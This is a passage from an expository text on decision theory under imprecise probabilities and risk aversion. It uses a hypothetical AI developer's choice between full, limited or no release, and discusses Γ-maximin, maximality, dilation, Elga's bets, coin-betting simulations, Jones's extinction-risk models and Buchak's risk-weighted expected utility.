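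Bradley also objects that these rules violate *independence*, the principle that a part of the decision shared by every option should not affect the choice. Suppose bet *c* pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, while bet *d* pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. The coin's bias is again unknown, so Γ-maximin favours *d*, which guarantees £2. Now add a fair die roll. On an odd number, the chosen bet goes ahead. On an even number, the player gets £6 on tails and nothing on heads, whichever bet they chose. Averaged over the die, *c* is worth £5 on heads and £3 on tails, while *d* is worth £1 on heads and £7 on tails. Γ-maximin now favours *c*, even though the added part is the same for both bets. Someone who cares about the guarantee on the whole gamble may accept this reversal, since the £6 on tails offsets *c*'s lack of a payout there.

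Minimax regret gives the right answer for the ten-heads bet, even with the extra penny, but it has the problem that its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose one bet wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, and another does the reverse. A person following minimax regret would take either bet if it were the only one on offer. If both were on offer, the same person would do nothing, because either bet could turn out £15 worse than the other, while doing nothing could turn out only £10 worse than the best bet.

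Bradley concludes that every rule more selective than maximality has a serious fault. On this view, a decision-maker should never choose an option that fails the maximality test, but an option can pass and still be unreasonable. The ten-heads bet with the extra penny passes, for example, because it is a penny better if the coin is certain to land tails.

### Choosing among the permissible options

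After ruling out withholding, the developer still has to choose between full release and limited release. Levi applies E-admissibility first and then compares the remaining options by their worst expected utilities, which favours limited release. Bradley objects that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose a person can take £3 for certain or bet on a coin of unknown bias, winning £10 on heads and nothing on tails. Both options are E-admissible, and the certain £3 has the better worst case. If a second bet is added that loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails, at least one of the bets is better in expectation than £3 whatever the coin's bias, so the £3 is no longer E-admissible. The person then switches to the first bet, because it has a better worst case than the second.

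The main example in DiGiovanni's Effective Altruism Forum essay *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) is whether a pause in AI development would make a global catastrophe more or less likely. DiGiovanni thinks that a person who cannot tell may reasonably suspend judgement about the total consequences and decide by other moral considerations, such as constraints on what one may do to others. Similarly, a developer might choose limited release because it had promised its users a cautious rollout, or because the public had not consented to the risk.

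DiGiovanni argues that a person's choice shows only what they thought best overall, in response to the common objection that everyone has to act in the end and that their choice reveals the probability they really believe. For example, if the developer chooses limited release to keep a promise, nobody can infer that it puts the probability of danger above 0.000444.

### The dispute over maximality

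An essay competition on related questions, held by the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay on third actions and mixed actions, the same kinds of option as the staged release and the lottery. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that justification comes in degrees, so one option can be better justified than another even if it is not better under every probability. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

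Critics of maximality think it discards useful information. The developer's best estimate is 0.0004, but maximality would give the same result if that estimate were 0.003, as long as the ends of the range stayed the same. A related complaint appears in the forum discussion *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*. One participant considers a forecaster who gives 10% as the low figure and 40% as the high one, and suggests that someone with no opinion about which is more likely to be right would weigh the two equally and use 25%. The reply was that this is an objection to using a range of probabilities at all, not to maximality.

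If the developer has good reason to treat 0.0004 as more plausible than 0.003, an interval alone fails to describe its beliefs, and no rule that uses only the interval can correct this. If it has no such reason, averaging the ends introduces a weighting that the evidence does not support. The result would also depend on the method of averaging. For an interval from 0.0001 to 0.004, the ordinary average of the ends is 0.00205, while the geometric mean is about 0.00063. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about attaching weights to all the probabilities in the set, and holds that declining to do so preserves the information that the evidence gives no sufficient reason to settle on one estimate.

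A sharper objection is that a single probability can outweigh all the others. Suppose the range runs from 0.0001 to 0.00044. Full release is better than limited release at every probability in that range, so it is the only permissible option. If the upper end moves to 0.00045, limited release also becomes permissible, even though it is better by only about 0.05 at that end and full release is better by 3.1 at the other. Nobody estimates such probabilities to the nearest hundred-thousandth, so an arbitrary choice of endpoint can decide whether the rule gives any guidance.

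DiGiovanni accepts that the endpoints are partly arbitrary, because the beliefs they represent are vague, but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number, and that having to make some arbitrary choices is no reason to make all of them arbitrarily. How much the endpoints matter depends on the case. In the original example, the result is the same for any lower end below 0.000444 and any upper end between 0.000444 and about 0.00596. A developer can check how far each end would have to move to change the answer, and the exact figure is a concern only if that distance is small.

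Critics have suggested changes that would reduce the influence of extreme probabilities. One is to ignore a small margin at each end of the range, but someone has to choose its size. Another is to compare the midpoints of the options' expected-utility ranges and treat the difference as a degree of support. This gives the same ranking as the even Hurwicz mixture, so it violates independence and does not distinguish the one-toss bet from the ten-toss bet. More complicated measures of support may avoid these faults, but a proponent would have to explain why some probabilities in the set count for more than others.

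The last complaint is that maximality permits too much. In DiGiovanni's example, a letter supporting a pause in AI development has nearly 34,000 signatures and gains about 6,000 more. This is some evidence for a pause, but someone who had no idea whether a pause would help may still have no idea afterwards. A person who wants the best consequences for everyone, for all time, may find that maximality permits almost every action. DiGiovanni thinks the enormous scope of that aim is arguably to blame, rather than maximality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes the inability to compare some options as a feature of imprecise probabilities, because they were introduced partly to represent such cases.

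DiGiovanni's defence is less helpful to a developer deciding about one system. The developer's aim is much narrower, and it still cannot choose between full and limited release, although maximality at least rules out withholding the system.

### Lotteries that every reviewer accepts

People who disagree about the best option may still find one they all consider good enough. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study AI deployments that go ahead only if every reviewer approves. Each reviewer assigns every option a value between 0 and 1 and accepts a lottery over the options if its expected value reaches that reviewer's own minimum. The people running the process cannot see these values or minimums and can only propose lotteries and hear yes or no.

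Here is an example from Choo and colleagues with three options and three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Every option falls below somebody's minimum. But all three reviewers accept a lottery that gives the options chances of 25%, 60% and 15%.

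To find such a lottery, the algorithm proposes one and asks the reviewers in turn. When a reviewer rejects it, the algorithm asks that reviewer about a series of other lotteries until it has worked out exactly which ones the reviewer would accept. It then proposes a lottery that satisfies everyone whose limits it has learned so far, and repeats the process until all the reviewers accept or no possible lottery remains. With *n* reviewers, *m* options and values rounded to multiples of ε, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

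*n*² + *nm* log(1/ε).

A version of the algorithm that samples reviewers at random needs fewer questions on average when there are many more reviewers than options. Choo and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of reviewers. If the algorithm finds that no acceptable lottery exists, the developer needs a new option, such as one with stronger safeguards.

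The same approach applies to the release example. Suppose one reviewer puts the probability of danger at 0.0001 and requires an expected utility of at least 6. Another puts it at 0.004 and requires only that release be no worse than withholding. The first rejects limited release, worth 5.899 by their estimate, and the second rejects full release, worth −30.04 by theirs. Both would accept a lottery with a 5% chance of full release and a 95% chance of limited release, because it is worth about 6.05 to the first and 0.38 to the second.

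The second reviewer might regret agreeing if the draw selected full release. Choo and colleagues mention mixing options without a single draw, by sending, say, 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and the rest to a safer one. For harms that add up request by request, this works like a lottery. But someone who needs only one dangerous answer can keep asking until the riskier model responds, so sending fewer requests to that model may barely reduce the chance of a disaster.

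## Learning and repeated choice with interval probabilities

A developer usually decides again after running more tests, so it needs a way to revise the credal set. The standard method applies Bayes' theorem separately to each probability distribution in the set and drops any that assigned zero probability to the new evidence. Suppose a system passes a test that a safe system is ten times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. A probability of danger of 0.0001 falls to about 0.00001, and one of 0.004 falls to about 0.0004. Full release is now the best option throughout the range, although the upper end is still about forty times the lower end.

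In this example, every probability in the set is paired with the same assumption about what a pass means. When those assumptions differ, updating can have stranger effects.

### Evidence that widens the interval

New evidence sometimes widens an interval, an effect statisticians call *dilation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Roger White. An observer knows nothing about whether some statement is true, so its probability runs from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, which lands with the statement showing.

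If the statement is true, the coin landed heads, and if it is false, the coin landed tails. The probability of heads was exactly 1/2 before the observer looked, but it therefore now equals the probability of the statement, which is anywhere from 0 to 1. The probability of heads would have widened to the same range if the negation had been showing.

White thinks this counts against credal sets, because seeing the statement seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. But it is irrelevant only for someone who gives the statement a probability of exactly 1/2. Anyone who thinks the statement is probably true should treat seeing it as evidence of heads. White also objects that the observer knows beforehand that the interval will widen to run from 0 to 1, and so should adopt that interval at once. The encyclopedia's answer is that the two possible results lead to different credal sets, even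 though both sets give the same interval for heads. Similarly, if a panel of reviewers all agreed that the coin was fair but disagreed about the statement, they would disagree about heads after seeing the result, and none of them would have made a mistake.

### Paying to avoid a free test

Dilation can give a developer who uses Γ-maximin a reason to turn down free information. Suppose everyone agrees that the system has a probability of exactly 0.0004 of being dangerous, and researchers offer to scan it for an internal signal that is either on or off. The signal is on in 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, or the other way round, and nobody has any idea which.

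If the signal is on, the probability of danger rises to about 0.0036 under the first hypothesis and falls to about 0.00004 under the second. If it is off, the figures are reversed. Either way, the developer ends up with a range from about 0.00004 to 0.0036.

Without the scan, the developer chooses full release, which has an expected utility of 5.996. After the scan, the lowest expected utility is about −25.9 for full release and about 2.4 for limited release, so the developer chooses limited release. The developer can foresee this choice before the scan, when the probability of danger is still 0.0004 under every member of the set and limited release has an expected utility of only 5.598. The developer would therefore give up as much as about 0.4 in expected utility to avoid the scan.

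This cannot happen to someone who maximises expected utility with a single probability. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of such a person's later decision. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision theories for them.

The example gives developers no general excuse to skip tests. The trouble comes from a test that nobody knows how to interpret, and the developer could first scan some systems already known to be dangerous. If the signal turns out to be on in most of those, the developer can choose limited release when it is on and full release when it is off. That policy is worth

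0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 if the system is safe,

0.1 × (−10,000) + 0.9 × (−1,000) = −1,900 if it is dangerous.

Its expected utility is about 8.84, 2.84 more than full release without a scan. A regulator should still be wary of a developer that declines a test on these grounds, because a developer afraid of the result could give the same explanation.

### Intervals that never narrow

A credal set can also fail to learn at all, a problem called *belief inertia*. Let *r* be the likelihood ratio of a test result. A prior probability of danger *p* becomes

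*rp*/(1 − *p* + *rp*).

Suppose the developer starts with a set of priors containing every probability from 0 to 1 and gets a very reassuring result, with *r* = 0.001. A prior of 0.5 falls to 0.001, but a prior of 0.999 falls only to about 0.5, and a prior of 0.999999 falls only to 0.999. Every value between 0 and 1 is the updated probability for some prior in the set, so the interval still runs from 0 to 1. Under Γ-maximin, this developer would withhold the system however many tests it passed.

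Walley regarded this as a natural consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that evidence can narrow a set of probabilities that represents only near-complete ignorance. If the developer starts with a range from 0 to 0.999, two independent results like the one above lower the upper end to about 0.001.

Leaving out the extremes does not always help. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) notes that a range from 0.1 to 0.9 also fails to narrow if the probability functions at its ends treat the evidence as irrelevant. If a reviewer thinks a dangerous system is as likely to pass the tests as a safe one, *r* is 1, and a probability of 0.004 stays at 0.004 after a thousand passes. The reviewer's view may be reasonable, and if it is, the developer needs a different kind of test.

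### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never have an imprecise probability. The argument uses two bets on a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". The person is offered bet A and then, immediately after deciding whether to take it, bet B. Below, *p* is the probability of H.

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain |
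|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25*p* |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | 25*p* − 10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money and will learn nothing about H in between. Someone who assigns H a single probability accepts A if that probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, and so always accepts at least one. If the probability instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for A and from −$7.50 to $10 for B. Maximality and E-admissibility then permit the person to refuse each bet when it is offered, and someone who refuses both gives up the $5 that accepting both would have guaranteed.

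A company could make the same mistake if one committee decided on a release that is beneficial if the system is safe, while another decided on safeguards that are useful if it is dangerous.

Elga considers using the midpoint of the interval, here 0.45. The person would then take at least one bet, but would also have to value a ticket paying $100 if H is true at exactly $45. Anyone who thinks the evidence is too vague to support a precise probability should be equally suspicious of that precise price.

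Γ-maximin avoids the problem if the person thinks ahead. Someone who has accepted A will accept B too, because the two bets together guarantee $5. Someone who has refused A will also refuse B and end up with nothing. A person who foresees both outcomes therefore accepts A. Elga originally listed a version of this rule among those that permit refusing both bets, but withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Chandler also replied, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014), that a rule of this kind forbids refusing both. However, as Elga notes in the errata, this rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid information.

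Another reply is that the person should choose a plan for the whole sequence and stick to it. The person may then refuse A only as part of a plan to accept B. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If Sally has refused A, her plan requires her to accept B. If she had been offered only B, she could have refused it, even though the possible gains and losses from B are the same in both cases. Elga finds a rule against breaking plans implausible unless the person dislikes breaking them.

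Defenders of *resolute choice* answer that people who keep to their plans can do better by their own standards, and in this case keeping to the plan avoids throwing away $5. This seems a good reason for an organisation to adopt binding plans, even if it does not show that Sally is irrational at the moment she refuses B. Peden and colleagues add that, in practice, people who judge whole sequences must remember what they chose earlier, while someone with a single probability need not. A company can keep written records for this purpose, provided the committee deciding on the safeguards reads them.

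The last reply is that refusing both bets is permissible. Levi accepted this consequence of his own theory. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also prove that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too much to prove with a pair of bets. The reply is most convincing when the second bet comes as a surprise. In Elga's case the person can see the certain $5 before making either choice, and planning to collect it seems better than defending the failure to do so.

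### Arguments from sure loss and from dominated plans

Elga's argument is a variant of the older Dutch book argument. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone will pay up to 0.3 for a ticket worth 1 if a system is dangerous, and up to 0.8 for a ticket worth 1 if it is safe. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for a total of 1.1, and they will get back exactly 1. A person whose prices obey the laws of probability, and who updates by Bayes' theorem, avoids such losses whether the bets are offered all at once or over time.

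This argument assumes that for each ticket the person has one price at which they would either buy or sell, and that they will take any combination of bets they would accept one at a time. The first assumption leaves out the people the argument is meant to convince. Someone whose probability for an event runs from 0.1 to 0.8 might buy the ticket for 0.1 or less, sell it for 0.8 or more, and do neither in between. They never face a certain loss on the ticket. Elga's bets are a stronger challenge because a person with this gap between buying and selling prices can miss a certain gain.

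*Complete-class arguments* are about plans instead of prices. A plan specifies what to do after each possible test result. In the scan example, once the researchers know that an "on" signal goes with danger, the sensible plan is limited release when the signal is on and full release when it is off. This plan averages 9.6 if the system is safe and −1,900 if it is dangerous. The reverse plan averages 6.4 and −9,100, which is worse in both states. Wald proved that in problems with finitely many states and options, where the decision-maker may also use lotteries, if a plan does not have the highest expected utility under any probability, another available plan does better in every state.

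The theorem assumes a complete list of states, fixed utilities, and a decision-maker who compares whole plans in advance. It does not determine which probability to use, so it permits always withholding the system, which is the best plan if the probability of danger is high enough. It also does not require anyone to hold a single probability. A person could keep an interval and apply E-admissibility to whole plans. That would rule out refusing both of Elga's bets, since no probability makes this the best plan. The theorem therefore supports this approach about as well as it supports precise expected utility, provided that the person then carries out the plan.

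### Simulated players betting on coins

These arguments concern what could go wrong in principle. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis describe simulations that measured how well precise and imprecise players do. In each game, a player sees four tosses of a coin of unknown bias and may bet on the fifth. The computer draws a random price δ between 0 and 1. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and abstaining pays nothing. Each test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, and players remember every toss they have seen. The coins land heads with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

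The precise player, called Stan, starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After *n* tosses with *h* heads, Stan's probability of heads is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The imprecise players tried nine decision rules. In the later studies, which give the details, they start with a range from 0.01 to 0.99, and after *n* tosses it runs

from (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 100) to (*h* + 99)/(*n* + 100).

For example, after 24 heads in 25 tosses, Stan's probability is about 0.93, while the imprecise range is still 0.2 to 0.984. If the price is 0.55, Stan bets on heads, but a player using Γ-maximin abstains because either bet could have a negative expected payoff.

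Stan made significantly higher average profits than the imprecise players. The advantage was clearest with strongly biased coins. Some imprecise players matched Stan on the other coins, but none did better. More surprisingly, Stan was also best at avoiding net losses. Every player loses some bets by bad luck, and the players that abstained early had fewer winnings to cover those losses.

*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) reports how often each player chose each action, averaged over 1,000 tests. The table shows the results for the coin that landed heads 90% of the time. A player who knew this would bet on heads in about 900 of the 1,000 games.

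| Player | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 898.9 | 101.1 | 0 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.25 | 868.6 | 131.4 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 855.9 | 118.7 | 25.4 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.75 | 849.5 | 112.2 | 38.3 |
| Γ-maximin | 830.4 | 92.9 | 76.7 |
| Γ-maximin, Dempster–Shafer updating | 830.7 | 93.6 | 75.7 |

The optimistic Hurwicz rule earned the most among the imprecise players and Γ-maximin the least. Interval dominance had by far the most net losses, because its players chose at random whenever the rule permitted several actions, so they sometimes bet on the wrong side.

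A wider set represents ignorance better but slows learning, a trade-off that Radzvilas and colleagues call the *ambiguity dilemma*. The slow learning comes largely from the priors they chose. Each prior at the ends of the range has the weight of 100 imaginary tosses, compared with two for Stan's prior. A set can start with the same range, 0.01 to 0.99, using priors that each have the weight of only two tosses. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, its range would be about 0.89 to 0.96, and a player using Γ-maximin would bet on heads, as Stan does. Radzvilas and colleagues acknowledge that a precise player with a badly chosen prior can do worse than the imprecise players.

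### Other ways to update

The 2024 study also tested whether players would do better by updating with *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which lets a person leave some of their belief uncommitted. These players began with 0.01 of their belief on heads, 0.01 on tails and 0.98 uncommitted. They combined this with the evidence from the tosses using a rule that discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, their range for heads was 0.206 to 0.976, slightly narrower than the imprecise players' range of 0.2 to 0.984. Each Dempster–Shafer player performed almost identically to the imprecise player with the same decision rule, even over the first five games.

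A rule called *Alpha Cut* speeds up learning by removing any member of the credal set that gave the evidence less than α times the highest probability that any member gave it. This solves the problem of belief inertia, but it can narrow the set too quickly. Suppose a developer starts with every probability of danger from 0 to 1 and sets α at 0.75. The system passes a test that safe systems pass 90% of the time and dangerous ones 10% of the time. The rule removes every prior above about 0.28, and updating the rest gives a range from 0 to about 0.04. After a second independent pass, the upper end is below 0.005, low enough for Γ-maximin to favour limited release. Yet someone who started with a single probability of 0.5, which the rule removed after the first test, would still be at about 0.012 after both passes and would withhold the system.

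Peden and colleagues raise the same objection with a coin example. With α at 0.75, Alpha Cut rules out a fair coin after a single head. They also found no significant difference in profits between an Alpha Cut player and an ordinary imprecise player when both used the optimistic Hurwicz rule.

They describe two further faults. An Alpha Cut player who starts from complete ignorance and sees one head has a range of 0.75 to 1 for heads, and still has that range after 200 heads in a row, when Stan's probability is 0.995. The player can also accept bets that are certain to lose money. After three heads and one tail, the range is about 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.72 to 0.96 for tails. If tickets on heads and on tails each cost 0.6, the player buys both for 1.2 and gets back 1.

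Both faults depend on how Peden and colleagues apply the rule. They set the lower limit for heads at three quarters of the upper limit, and do the same separately for tails. If the rule instead tested each member against the whole record, 200 heads in a row would remove a member that gave every toss a fixed 0.75 chance of heads, because that member gives such a run a probability of about 10⁻²⁵.

### From coins to catastrophes

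The coin simulations are evidence against the idea that a cautious-looking rule always loses less. But their design favours fast learners, because every game supplies five more tosses of the same coin, and even a small sample reveals a strong bias. A developer has no such record for catastrophes. If Stan treated each full release as a toss and saw no disasters, Stan's probability of disaster would fall below 0.000444, the point at which full release becomes better than limited release, only after 2,250 safe releases. The upper end of the imprecise players' range would take more than 222,000 safe releases to fall that far. Both figures hold only if every release carries the same risk, but each new system differs from the last.

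The losses also differ. A player in the coin game can lose at most 1 per game and always has enough money to continue. In the release example, one disaster cancels the benefit of a thousand safe full releases, and a real disaster might leave nobody to make the next decision. Average profit over 1,000 games is therefore a poor guide to a choice where the developer may not recover from a single mistake. It is a better guide to choices that a developer makes thousands of times and can soon check, such as which suspicious accounts to block.

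## Risk aversion through curved utility and through risk weighting

A developer who knew that the probability of danger was exactly 0.0004 might still dislike the gamble. This would be aversion to *risk*, a dislike of widely spread outcomes, rather than to ambiguity. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two bets on a fair coin. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected payoff of 4.5, but hardly anyone would find them equally attractive.

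A decision theory can allow for risk aversion while using a single, precise probability for each outcome. It can keep expected utility and let each extra gain add less utility than the one before, or it can give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

### Utility that flattens as people get richer

An extra $1,000 usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists often represent this with the function

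u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1.

Here *c* is a person's annual consumption, and γ, the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*, sets how quickly utility flattens as consumption rises. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, with the utility of death at 0. If γ is above 1, utility never exceeds ū, however much people consume, whereas logarithmic utility has no upper limit.

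In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses this function to work out how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In the simplest version of the model, running an advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and carries a 1% chance of extinction per year, a figure Jones describes as made up for illustration. Society chooses in advance how many years to run the AI, faces all the risk at once and, if it survives, enjoys the higher consumption forever. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1*T*), and the probability of survival is e^(−0.01*T*).

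Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

v(c) < g/δ,

where *g* is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk. The quantity v(c) measures how much one more year alive is worth, in multiples of annual consumption, and equals u(c) divided by c × u′(c). For Americans today, this value is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. With *g*/δ at 10, society should stop when the value of a year of life reaches 10. The table gives the results, with today's consumption as 1.

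| γ | Value of a year of life | Final consumption | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2, society should stop taking the risk after becoming 57% richer.

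The threshold *B*/(*B* + *L*) helps explain the difference. Today's utility is 6 in all three cases, so the loss from extinction, *L*, is 6. With logarithmic utility, a single offer to become 55 times richer, with no growth otherwise, has a gain *B* of 4, so it is worth taking if the risk is below 4/10, or 40%. If γ is 2, utility can never exceed 7, so the gain is slightly less than 1 and the threshold is about 14%. Even infinite consumption would raise the threshold only to 1/7.

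The logarithmic result is also sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If that risk were 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ would be 5. That is less than today's value of 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

A fuller version of the model includes 2% annual growth without AI, an ordinary death rate of 1% a year, and a one-time extinction risk. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

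| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make much more difference than greater wealth when γ is 2 or 3. Extra years of life are not subject to the limit on the utility of consumption, and they directly offset the years that extinction would take. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering only the interests of existing people, who will otherwise die of something else. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting even when extra years of life have diminishing value.

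These conclusions depend on how one values a population. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, although many would consider extinction worse. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because the model then counts the welfare of a much larger future population. Readers who do not think a larger population can compensate for a high chance of extinction have reason to reject that figure.

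Allowing for growth without AI also makes the simplest version of the model more cautious. In an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year when the AI is off. In the case this affects most, the time that society should run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the $10 million that American policymakers typically assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. With γ at 2 and no weight on future generations, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases Jones simulates, and the optimal amount averages more than 8%. Spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and the money would do little to reduce it.

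The growth rate may also be lower than 10%. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that tasks AI cannot yet do will delay the large economic gains, and that the dangers may come sooner because a malicious person needs to break only one weak link, such as a virology lab's security. In the earlier model, if growth with AI were 5% a year and the risk stayed at 1%, society should not run the AI at all.

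### Risk-weighted expected utility

Curved utility cannot explain every cautious choice that seems reasonable. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. Her utility is linear in the number of species, so curvature cannot explain her choice.

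Lara Buchak, a philosopher, has developed a theory that permits Sheila's choice. It adds a *risk function* r, which turns the probability of doing at least as well as some outcome into a weight. The function rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. For an option whose possible utilities, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the *risk-weighted expected utility* is

u₁ + r(q₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(q₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(qₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

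where qⱼ is the probability of getting at least uⱼ. The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the weight of the chance of getting it. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², a half chance has a weight of only a quarter, so the second reserve is worth 25 to Sheila.

In the release example, with a probability of danger of 0.0004 and r(q) = q², the scores are

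full release: −10,000 + 0.9996² × 10,010 = 1.99,

limited release: −1,000 + 0.9996² × 1,006 = 5.20,

and 0 for withholding. The developer therefore chooses limited release, whereas expected utility favours full release by 5.996 to 5.598.

With this risk function, an option is worth the expected value of the worse of two independent attempts. The chance that at least one of two attempts turns out dangerous is nearly twice the chance for a single attempt. More generally, if r(q) = q^k, the weight on danger is

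1 − (1 − *p*)^k ≈ k*p*

when *p* is small. The probability of danger that the developer will tolerate therefore falls by a factor of about k.

| Risk function | Full release is best | Limited release is best | Withholding is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| q (expected utility) | below 0.000444 | 0.000444 to 0.00596 | above 0.00596 |
| q² | below 0.000222 | 0.000222 to 0.00299 | above 0.00299 |
| q^2.58 | below 0.000172 | 0.000172 to 0.00231 | above 0.00231 |

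The last row represents someone close to the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable, who cares five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. Even this person accepts more than a third of the risk that an expected-utility maximiser would. The evidence in the example leaves a much wider range, with an upper probability forty times the lower one.

A developer who is also averse to ambiguity could compute these scores for each probability in the range and, as in Γ-maximin, compare the options by their lowest scores. With r(q) = q², the score for limited release falls to −2.03 at a probability of 0.004, so this developer would withhold the system.

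Multiplying every utility by 1,000 multiplies every score by 1,000 and does not change the thresholds. Pettigrew notes that this holds for the theory in general. A risk-averse developer of this kind is more cautious than an expected-utility maximiser by the same factor whether the stakes are small or large.

The factor depends heavily on the shape of the risk function close to certainty, which ordinary choices, such as bets on coin tosses, may reveal little about. For example, r(q) = 1 − √(1 − q) gives a half chance a weight of about 0.29, so someone who uses it is slightly less cautious about a coin toss than someone who uses q². But it gives a 0.0004 chance of disaster a weight of 0.02, fifty times the probability. Limited release then scores about −14, so the developer withholds.

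### Allais's choices and the sure-thing principle

The best-known evidence for a theory of this kind comes from choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, presents them as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
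| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D, but no assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both preferences consistent with maximising expected utility. If we set the utility of $0 to 0, preferring B to A requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and preferring C to D requires the opposite.

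Risk weighting allows a person to prefer both B to A and C to D. If $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 2 and r(q) = q², then A scores 0.990 and B scores 1, while C scores 0.020 and D scores 0.012. An extra 1% chance of getting nothing lowers the score more when the person would otherwise be certain to win something than when they will probably get nothing anyway.

Critics reply that it shouldn't. On tickets 1 to 89, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. According to the *sure-thing principle*, a form of the independence principle that Γ-maximin also violates, anyone who prefers B to A should therefore prefer D to C.

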